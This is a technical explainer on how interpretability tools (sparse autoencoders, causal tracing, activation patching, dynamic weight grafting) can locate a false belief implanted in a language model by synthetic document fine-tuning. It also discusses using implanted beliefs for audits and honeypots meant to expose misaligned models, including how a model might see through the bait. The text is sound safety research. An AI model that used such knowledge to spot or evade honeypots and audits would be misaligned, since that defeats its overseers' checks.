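# Using sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis to find where a fine-tuned language model stores an implanted false belief

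## What it means to look for a stored belief

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. What it learns about the world is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, and if that text is invented, the model can end up producing false statements. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside such networks, and two of their methods can help investigate how the invented text changed the model. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal state into parts that a person can try to name, and circuit analysis traces how those parts combine to produce an answer.

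The running example is the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450 °F, where ordinary recipes give 350 °F. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on this claim and other bad baking advice, such as using frozen butter. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted a longer version in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They class the claim as "egregious", their label for falsehoods that conflict with basic knowledge. Such claims are the hardest to implant.

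After this training, the model may well recommend 450 °F. A researcher examining its internals must answer three questions separately: which weight changes made that answer possible, what appears in the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes anew for every prompt) when a user asks about cakes, and whether the model treats the claim as true.

Implanting false beliefs has uses in AI safety. Some researchers do it to build test models for audits, in which one team trains a hidden quirk into a model and another tries to find it. If the training leaves an unusually obvious internal trace, finding the quirk shows little about how well the auditors' methods work. Others implant beliefs to create honeypots, situations designed to expose a misaligned model. A honeypot may fail if the model internally represents the bait as false. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing hazardous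 knowledge with plausible falsehoods, but this offers no protection if someone can still recover the true version from the weights.

### How the claim gets into the model

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) starts from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. A language model turns that description into thousands of documents of many kinds, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The target model then trains on these documents as it did in pretraining, by predicting each next piece of text, and not on questions with approved answers. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed in as many ordinary web pages, so that the model would be less inclined to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Usually the original weights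 stay frozen and the training adjusts only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices whose product it adds to a weight matrix:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, an adapter of rank 64 has about one million adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself.

Slocum and colleagues normally used rank-64 adapters, but they also tried rank 1. At rank 1, one pass over the documents implanted beliefs much less well, but ten passes restored strong performance. The weight change that carries a claim can therefore be very small, which is encouraging for anyone trying to find it. It may still be hard to interpret, because the same weights can also encode the documents' style, vocabulary and invented experts, and nothing in the adapter separates these from the part about oven temperature.

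### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; some models treat "450" as one token and others take it digit by digit. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (8,192 of them in Llama 3.3 70B), and that vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it:

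x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Nothing overwrites the stream, although a later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from them to the current position's vector. A head cannot read from later positions, so in the question "At what temperature do you bake a cake?" the vector at "temperature" contains nothing about cakes. The model can combine the two ideas only at "cake" or after it. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately, multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by another matrix.

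After the last layer the unembedding, one more matrix, converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Higher logits mean likelier next tokens. In a model that has "450" and "350" as single tokens, the contest between the implanted temperature and the original one comes down to a single number at the point where the model is about to give the temperature:

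logit(450) − logit(350) = (u₄₅₀ − u₃₅₀) · x_final

Here u₄₅₀ and u₃₅₀ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Because x_final is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLP layers added, one can calculate how much each of them pushed towards 450. A rescaling step just before the unembedding complicates the arithmetic a little.

Measuring the difference is better than measuring the answer alone, because SDF does not necessarily erase the old fact. Slocum and colleagues include a reasoning transcript from Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, after training on the cake documents. The transcript mentions both temperatures and describes 350 °F as common advice, but it ends with 450 °F. A full account of where the claim is stored would have to explain both where the new temperature comes from and how it comes to be chosen over the old one.

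### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A single coordinate of the residual stream rarely means anything by itself. Sparse autoencoders rest on a different assumption: that properties correspond to directions in the space of activations, that there are many more such directions than coordinates, and that only a few are active at any moment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of these directions from a large sample of activation vectors. Given a vector x, it computes

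f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so f holds one number, zero or positive, for each dictionary entry. The columns of W_dec are the directions, normally of length 1, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows when more entries are active or when their activations are larger, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In this field, "feature" usually means one dictionary entry with its direction.

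A toy case can be worked by hand. Take a residual stream with three coordinates and a dictionary of four features:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baking | (1, 0, 0) | −2.5 |
| 2. Temperatures in °F | (0, 1, 0) | −2.5 |
| 3. Doubtful statements | (0, 0, 1) | −2.5 |
| 4. Oven settings in recipes | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 |

Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, b_dec is zero, and the activation is x = (1.8, 2.4, 0.5). Multiplying by W_enc gives 1.8, 2.4 and 0.5 for the first three features, and 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.0 for the fourth. Adding the biases gives −0.7, −0.1, −2.0 and 3.0. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so f = (0, 0, 0, 3), and the reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0). The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, so with λ = 1 the total loss is 3.25. Using the first three features at 1.8, 2.4 and 0.5 would reconstruct x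 exactly, but the total loss would be 4.7.

The result is tidy: one active feature, "oven settings in recipes". It is also missing something. The activation had a small component in the direction of doubt, and the decomposition dropped it into the error term. If the question is whether a model regards 450 °F as true, that component might have been the part worth having. The label has a gap as well, since it fits 350 °F just as well as 450 °F, and a dictionary learned from the original model's activations may have no entry that tells them apart. (Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from two models together, are a response to this second problem.)

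People, or other models, label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. In an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Slocum and colleagues found a feature that responded to questions such as how much helium it would take to float an elephant, and they labelled it "hypothetical". The label is sensible, but it is inferred from a small number of examples, and the training objective contains nothing about meaning that would guarantee it.

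Even a perfect list of features would show only what is present at one position in one layer, not what put a feature there or whether later components use it. Explaining that requires finding a circuit, which is a set of connected components or features that produces a given behaviour. In a hypothetical circuit for the cake question, an early MLP layer might add oven-temperature information at "cake", an attention head might carry it to the final position, and a late MLP layer might raise the logit for "450". To establish such a circuit, a researcher would have to intervene, for instance by replacing the attention head's output with the same head's output from the original model, and see the answer move back towards 350 °F.

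### Storage, mere recall and belief

Here, storage means the weight change that makes the claim available, as distinct from the activations in which the claim appears during one run. If an unmodified model's system prompt includes the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, the claim will be present in the activations, and quite possibly in the answer, although no weight has changed. After SDF, the weights remain changed whether or not the prompt mentions cakes. A feature that becomes active on a cake question is therefore evidence about activations and does not locate the storage. For example, a feature seen in layer 30 may be the downstream effect of a weight change in layer 10.

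Mere recall means reproducing the claim when something cues it, without representing it as true or reasoning from it. Suppose a user asks the fine-tuned model, "At what temperature do you bake a cake?", and it replies "450 °F", as it was trained to. The weights might hold little more than a link from words about cakes and temperature to the string "450". The model might instead have learned to answer as if the claim were true while still representing it as false. Or it might represent 450 °F as the correct temperature and use that figure wherever oven heat matters. The reply would be the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

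This problem has been observed in experiments. Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 40,000 documents, varying the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. The least varied set only paraphrased the universe context. The resulting models did about equally well on direct questions, but those trained on more varied documents did much better on tests of whether they used the claim in other reasoning. In another experiment, they prompted a model to pretend that the false account was true. It did well on open-ended and two-option questions about the claim, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

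One remedy is to ask questions further from the claim. Slocum and colleagues asked for a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run. This kind of question is part of a wider set of behavioural measures of belief depth. It rules out the possibility that the model has only learned to link a particular wording to a number. It is less able to rule out role-play, because models given the claim only in their prompt also used it in such estimates, then often abandoned it when challenged. A model's behaviour can also vary with context. Wang and colleagues trained Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the false law to solve a physics problem but identified the true one when shown both accounts side by side.

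How much it matters to look inside the model depends on what "belief" means. Wang and colleagues define it loosely as behaving consistently with a fact across a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any stronger sense. By that definition, enough behavioural testing would show whether a model holds a belief, and looking inside would be useful but not necessary. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use the word in a similar way but do not trust behaviour to show whether a model believes something, because the model may only have learned to follow the facts it is given. Their own training adds to this concern, because they rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without citing the prompt as its source. They acknowledge that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

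Examining a model's internals does not automatically show whether it believes a claim either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF worked requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief of a language model, and that role-play and sensitivity to context remain concerns. Researchers know which claim the documents contained but still have to find out whether the model believes it, so an SDF model does not provide ready ground truth for testing belief detectors.

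The behavioural definition is a reasonable starting point for practical purposes, and "implanted belief" is a working label for whatever SDF produced. But no one can test every context, and a honeypot matters most in the untested ones. Internal evidence is useful if it helps predict what the model will do there. A truth probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones by their activations, tests whether the claim registers as true. Circuit analysis tests how the model uses the claim. If the model has only a link from a cue to "450", interrupting that link should change the answer to the direct question but not the bakery budget. If the model uses one stored claim for both, the same intervention should affect both.

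## Preparing the facts, the models and the controls

Fine-tuning a model on 40,000 documents about cakes to change the oven temperature it recommends also teaches it the documents' style and vocabulary, tends to make it bring up baking more often, and may make it worse at unrelated tasks. Comparing its activations with the original model's shows all these changes mixed together. To separate them, a researcher needs a suitable fact, evidence that the model believes it, and several extra models to compare against.

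### Choosing the fact

Slocum and colleagues sort their false claims into four classes by how plausible each claim is before any training and whether it falls before or after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends).

| Class | Example | What the original training data contains |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
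| Before knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened, though the claim is conceivable |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that plainly contradicts the claim |

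The class affects what a researcher can find inside the model. For an event after the cutoff, the weights hold no established rival answer, so a researcher can study how the model learns a new claim but not how that claim displaces an old one. Fine-tuning may also produce little change to measure. The original Llama 3.3 70B already leaned towards many of the after-cutoff claims, because Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false claims were that these events had not happened.

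Egregious claims have the opposite problem, because the implanted belief may be too fragile to leave a clear trace. If an internal method finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the model never held the belief. The rival answer is well established, though, which makes it easy to study how it competes with the implanted one. Truth probes also have more trouble telling implanted claims from true statements when the claims are more plausible.

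These classes are only rules of thumb, but a researcher can measure plausibility on the model itself. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false option. This predicted how well SDF would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their tests (1 would be perfect prediction). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well. The multiple-choice check takes little compute, and a researcher can run it before generating any documents.

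The cake example is an egregious claim, which makes it good for studying how a model comes to favour 450 °F over 350 °F but risky as the first test of a new method. Pairing it with a before-cutoff claim makes sense, because that kind of claim also has a rival answer but is easier to implant. A claim about a named person has a further advantage, because some localisation methods are used to look for information at the tokens of the subject's name.

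### Confirming that there is a belief to find

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts from the four classes, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They compared SDF with two other methods.

One comparison method was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The other method was AlphaEdit, a mechanistic editing method that directly calculates a change to selected weights. It treats a weight matrix as a kind of lookup table. The activation at the last token of a subject, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", is the key, and AlphaEdit changes the matrix so that this key leads to "450 °F" instead of "350 °F". Because AlphaEdit works on single statements, the researchers first had to break each universe context into one-sentence claims.

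They then tested how widely each model used its claim:

- Downstream tasks asked for a piece of work in which the claim mattered indirectly, such as code for a smart oven.
- Questions about causal implications asked about a consequence without mentioning the claim, such as the safety rules for heat in a commercial bakery.
- Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from general knowledge, included the bakery maintenance budget.

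Other tests challenged the belief. In one, the prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim was true. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim in a four-turn debate.

Prompted models and SDF models both used their claims in the indirect tasks, although both did worse on downstream tasks involving egregious facts. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and its models did poorly throughout. Under pressure, prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it. Some SDF models defended the claim with details from the universe context, but beliefs in egregious facts were less stable.

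When Slocum and colleagues had an SDF version of Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, it switched which claim it favoured partway through in no more than 10% of cases. They also translated the direct questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and the SDF models favoured the false claims about as often as in English, although all the training documents were in English. This makes it less likely that the models had simply learned to link English phrases to an answer.

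These results are good evidence that SDF can produce something worth looking for, but the scores cover only responses that clearly fitted either the false account or the true one. A language model judged the fit, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. For direct questions about events after the cutoff, they also excluded refusals, which made up about 20% of the fine-tuned model's responses and 50% of the original's. The discarded responses are worth keeping for internal analysis, because a hedged answer may come from a prompt that activates both the old and new claims.

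The comparison with AlphaEdit is also a little uneven, because AlphaEdit was designed to replace one object with another and Slocum and colleagues tried to use it to implant a long narrative. If a rewritten sentence had too little context, the model couldn't connect it to the others. If it had too much, the activation that served as the key became noisy. Adding more rewrites didn't reliably help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is poorly suited to complex claims, but not whether some other small, local weight change could implant one.

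Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more. Repeating a small set of documents was a reasonable substitute for adding new ones only when the claim was plausible. With the number of training steps held constant, cutting the unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief in one egregious claim from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions. The documents' apparent credibility made little difference, whether they cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Agreeing with the universe context and stating the claim clearly mattered more.

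### The comparison models

Each comparison model should have something in common with the SDF model, but not the implanted belief. Anything that appears in both models is then unlikely to be specific to that belief.

| Comparison model | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The original model | The feature or circuit existed before training |
| The original model with the claim in its prompt | The activity appears whenever the text contains the claim |
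| A model trained on synthetic documents about true facts | The change comes from synthetic text or recent training |
| A model trained on similar documents that omit the claim | The change comes from the topic, style or vocabulary |
| A mechanically edited model | The change accompanies any edit that produces the new answer |
| Checkpoints with equally strong belief | One model merely expresses the claim more often |

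Slocum and colleagues used a true-fact control in their probing experiments. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and kept another 20 facts out of the training. A classifier that had only learned to recognise synthetic training would misclassify the implanted true facts. The true and false facts aren't perfectly matched, because a model may already know a true fact and have less to learn from the documents.

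For the cake claim, the control that omits the fact could use the same document types, invented experts and baking vocabulary, but never give an oven temperature. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used a simpler control in an experiment on animal-welfare values. They replaced each synthetic document with ordinary educational web text of the same length in tokens, and put both models through the same later training. This accounts for the general effect of extra training, but it can't separate the effect of a claim from that of the topic and style of the documents that contain it, so the cake-specific version is worth the extra effort.

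An AlphaEdit model can also serve as a test case for localisation, because the researcher knows exactly which matrices the edit changed. If a method can't find a known edit, there is little reason to trust its results on an SDF model.

Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests a control for exposure without belief. They trained a model on synthetic chats in which the system prompt described the false claim, said it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When tested without that prompt, the model didn't believe the claim. Any internal change that this model shares with a believing model probably comes from processing the claim many times. The fair comparison is with a model trained on ordinary synthetic chats, which can implant beliefs about as well as documents if the model is trained on both the user's and the assistant's text. Labelling the documents as false would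 be a poor control because such labels reduced belief only for egregious facts.

Models matched for strength of belief can still differ in other ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to express each of three behaviours, one of which was a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models expressed each behaviour at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points of a reference model. The SDF cake models based on OLMo 2 expressed the false beliefs slightly less often.

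Interpretability tools still identified the behaviour much more easily with some training methods than with others. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across the three behaviours, it was right 41.1% of the time on the trained models but only 16.3% on "student" models that had learned from those models' outputs. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models.

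These models had only about a billion parameters, and the cake beliefs were hard to read in most of them, so the exact figures may not carry over to a 70-billion-parameter model. The result still supports implanting the same fact with at least two training recipes, because a feature that appears under only one may be caused by the recipe rather than the fact.

### When the model mentions the topic everywhere

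A model trained only on synthetic documents often brings up their subject where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained one on the false claim that the ALS drug Relyvrio had strong trial results and unanimous support for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. When asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model could mention Relyvrio. A cake model trained the same way might have baking features active on all sorts of text. These features would stand out in a comparison with the original model, and a researcher could easily mistake them for the implanted belief.

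Slocum and colleagues found a simple way to tell prominence from belief. They told models that their recent training had included some false information and asked what it was, then did the same for true information. The models mentioned the implanted subject at similar rates in both cases. This suggests that the subject was easily available to them, but doesn't show that they had classed it as true or false.

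The web pages in the usual training mixture reduce the problem, because the model also has to predict text unrelated to the claim. A masked document tag reduces it further. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss, the prediction error that training minimises. The model therefore learns to predict the text after the tag, but not the tag itself. Because so many training documents open with the claim, a model trained without the tag can reduce its loss by predicting the claim at the start of almost any text. The tag allows the model to link much of that prediction to the tag instead.

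Using both measures together nearly removed the models' ability to identify what they had been trained on and weakened the belief only a little. The models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced these mentions too, but it also weakened the belief somewhat.

The tag makes the model's internals harder to study because part of what the model learned depends on a cue that is missing from normal prompts. Researchers should therefore record activations both with and without the tag. Nutter and colleagues found that tags also weakened the intended behaviour in their models, by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale after ordinary SDF.

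Mixing in unrelated text does not guarantee that the belief will be harder to read from the activations. Szablewski and colleagues used a one-to-one mixture and compared eight pairs of models using activation oracles. Accuracy fell substantially in two pairs, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Mixing helps control what the model says, but experiments still need the same-topic control.

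Some traces are easier to remove by changing the training documents. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model about its "surprising beliefs" often revealed the implanted fact. Their documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text did, which probably explains why the question worked. A small batch of documents is worth checking for such words, and for recurring invented names, before the full set is generated.

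### When made-up things start to seem real

SDF can also change how a model treats things that the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues call one such change reality drift. They tested it with 50 real entities, such as penicillin, 49 well-known fictional ones and 47 that they had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. Their prompts included "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and they compared the probabilities of the two possible completions. Averaging over several wordings, they calculated

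separation = mean P(real) for real entities − mean P(real) for made-up entities

Reality drift is the fall in this number after training. The two completions sometimes received only a small share of the model's total probability, so the researchers also sampled full answers and had another model judge them. The results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.974.

They measured the effect of SDF on Qwen3-14B with five false claims, including a 2015 eruption of Vesuvius, an Olympic 100-metre gold for the singer Ed Sheeran and a Python textbook by Queen Elizabeth II. They also tried training the adapter on the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to act as an assistant, and then adding the finished adapter to the chat model:

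W_transferred = W_chat + Δ_base

Δ_base is the weight change learned on the base model. This is called grafting, but it differs from dynamic weight grafting, which swaps weights at chosen token positions during a run. All values below are averages over the five claims, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Qwen3-14B version | Belief in the false claim | Separation of real from made-up | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
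| Before training | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| SDF on the chat model | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Earlier SDF checkpoint, matched for belief | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Transferred adapter | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 |

Ordinary SDF reduced the separation by about 20 points. Roughly 13 came from made-up entities seeming more real, and the other 7 from real entities seeming less so. The transferred adapter reduced the separation by only about 7 points. Its weaker belief doesn't explain the difference, because the earlier SDF checkpoint had a similar level of belief and a lower separation than the fully trained model.

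If fine-tuning has made the model worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones in general, an implanted claim may look more like a true statement for reasons that have little to do with the claim itself. Every test of whether the model represents a claim as true should therefore include unrelated true and false statements for comparison.

The blurring can be severe. In Qwen3-14B models that Nutter and colleagues trained to show behavioural quirks, separation fell from 87.4 to 31.4 after ordinary SDF, and the probability the models assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. Separation measured by linear truth probes on those models' activations also fell, from 30.0 points to 9.7, or to 18.6 with transferred adapters. The document tag helped here too, lowering the probability that made-up entities were real from 58.8% to 27.7% after ordinary SDF.

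Transfer is promising, but it doesn't always implant the belief. On the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model, Nutter and colleagues found that belief in the documents' invented entities reached 48.3 with a transferred adapter and 92.6 with ordinary SDF. When they judged the model's own written answers instead, the figures were 0 and 90. The transferred adapter's low drift on that model may partly reflect a weaker implant.

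*Graft organisms*, a public collection of adapters for values and quirks, reports a related failure on the 7-billion-parameter version. An adapter trained on the checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage had essentially no effect on the chat model, while one trained on an instruction-trained checkpoint worked as well as one trained directly on the chat model. Anyone who transfers an adapter should therefore repeat the behavioural tests. A transferred adapter may also store the claim differently from a directly trained one, so it is best to analyse both.

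### What to save

Small differences in versions can undo a careful comparison. The instructions for *Graft organisms* warn that an adapter won't behave as reported if someone loads it onto the default version of a model when it was trained on an earlier one. Each adapter in the collection comes with its training settings, the code version and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its weights. For a study of an implanted belief, the following are worth keeping:

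- the exact version of the original chat model and, for adapter transfer, of the base model
- the SDF adapter as a separate file, with its training settings, random seed and hash
- checkpoints from throughout training (Nutter and colleagues saved eight per claim), so that it is possible to match models for belief later
- the comparison models, including at least one that learned the same fact through a different training recipe
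- the universe context, synthetic documents and web pages, in the order in which the model saw them
- prompts that ask for the claim directly, depend on it indirectly, challenge it or have nothing to do with it, with and without the document tag
- unrelated true and false statements, along with lists of real and made-up entities
- every model's full responses, including refusals and ambiguous answers, with its scores for belief, over-mention and reality drift

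## Finding which weights and token positions carry the fact

The adapter saved after SDF contains the whole weight change, but this locates the claim only loosely. An adapter usually changes matrices throughout the network, and those changes act on every token the model reads. For the cake claim, localisation means trying to find which of the changed matrices lead to the answer 450 °F, and whether they affect the answer when the model reads "cake" or later, when it is about to give the temperature.

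### Early work on facts from pretraining

Researchers first studied this question with true facts that models had learned in pretraining. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which damages a model's input and then repairs one internal activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", causal tracing takes three runs:

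1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the model carry on from there.

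Two differences in probability summarise the result:

total effect = P_clean(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. That token comes before "is in downtown", so the vector there must hold information about the Space Needle that could help answer several different questions. Restoring only the output of the MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

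They tested this idea by changing weights. Their editing method, ROME, relies on the same lookup-table picture as AlphaEdit, which failed to implant coherent beliefs in the behavioural tests. It inserts a new entry into one MLP matrix W:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the subject's key. The vector Λ is chosen so that this key produces the new answer, and C describes how keys vary across ordinary text, which helps the edit leave other entries unchanged. The change has rank 1. It produced the new answer in 99.8% of 10,000 test cases, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this score alone is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

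Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the steps between the subject and the answer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, using only facts that the model got right. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of several layers, rather than restoring activations. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the question before it receives the answer from the subject's tokens.

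Geva and colleagues also examined what information the vector at the subject's last token contains. They converted the vector into scores for every word in the vocabulary and checked the top 50 against Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half the words matched. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. Early MLP layers thus add many facts about an entity at the entity's own tokens, a process called subject enrichment.

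The model still has to pick out the answer from these other facts. In GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words read from the subject's vector at the layers where attention moved it to the top. For 68.2% of prompts, the model's eventual answer was the highest-scoring word in a vector that at least one attention layer added to the last token. For MLP layers, the figure was 31.3%. Converting intermediate vectors into words is approximate, particularly in early layers, but the experiments that blocked attention did not depend on it.

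### Editing success is poor evidence of location

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also help predict which layer is best to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers and how well ROME could replace the fact by editing each of those layers.

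Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Edits to the usual layers worked even though tracing located many of the facts elsewhere.

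ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left tracing very little to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained much less there, 58.5% on average across all the combinations, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

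Many layers may store a given fact, and an edit in one layer may override information that others have added. This possibility undermines the common practice of confirming a suspected location by editing it and seeing whether the answer changes. If editing layer 20 of the cake model brings back 350 °F, the implanted claim may still have been stored elsewhere.

Causal tracing could still be right about activations despite this result. Hase and colleagues point out that tracing measures where information is present during a run, not where an edit would work best. Their experiments also used short factual sentences and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

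A researcher who implants a claim using SDF has the weights from before and after the model learned it, whereas nobody has such a pair for older facts, such as GPT-J's knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The researcher can therefore test the learned change itself, without writing a new edit and hoping that it changes the same part of the model.

### What activation patching leaves unclear

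Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. The two runs can use different prompts, as in causal tracing, or the same prompt in two models. For the cake claim, the procedure could be:

1. Give the fine-tuned model the prompt "The right oven temperature for baking a cake is" and save its activations.
2. Give the original model the same prompt.
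3. At one layer and one token, replace the original model's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the original model finish its computation, and measure how far logit(450) − logit(350) has moved towards its value in the fine-tuned model.
5. Repeat this for other layers, tokens and components.

If patching the residual stream at "cake" after layer 20 makes the original model favour 450, the patched activations contain the information needed for that answer. Any layer up to that point could have added it, because the residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs. The patch also overwrites everything the original model had computed at that position.

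Replacing the output of a single attention head or MLP layer is more precise, but it has a similar problem. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the MLP in layer 10, which now adds information about 450 °F at the "cake" token, and an attention head in layer 25 carries this information to the last token. Patching the head's output into the original model will make it output 450, even though fine-tuning didn't change the head's weights.

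The difference can be written down. Let f be a component's function and x its input, with "pre" for the original model and "ft" for the fine-tuned one. Activation patching changes the component's output by

f_ft(x_ft) − f_pre(x_pre) = [f_ft(x_ft) − f_ft(x_pre)] + [f_ft(x_pre) − f_pre(x_pre)]

The first bracket comes from the changed input and is information the component passes on. The second comes from the changed weights and is what the component adds. Activation patching measures the effect of their sum. For the attention head in layer 25, the second bracket is zero.

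### Dynamic weight grafting

Dynamic weight grafting isolates the second bracket. It gives a component its fine-tuned weights but runs it on the input that the partly original model produces. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

The method uses a mask γ that has a value of 0 or 1 for every component c and token position t:

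θ_c(t) = θ_c^pre if γ_c(t) = 0

θ_c(t) = θ_c^ft if γ_c(t) = 1

A component can be as small as one weight matrix, such as the matrix that computes attention queries in layer 12, or as large as a whole layer. The algorithm processes the prompt one token at a time:

1. Look up which components the mask selects for the current token.
2. Replace their original weights with the fine-tuned ones.
3. Run the model on this token, and save the attention keys and values it produces.
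4. Put the original weights back and move on to the next token.

Later tokens read the saved keys and values through attention. If the researcher uses the fine-tuned weights only at "cake", the last token runs on the original weights but can still read the keys and values that the fine-tuned weights computed at "cake". If the researcher uses the fine-tuned weights only at the last token, they have to produce the answer from the original model's representation of "cake".

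For a LoRA model, the same operation amounts to switching the adapter on and off:

W_c(t) = W_c + γ_c(t) B_c A_c

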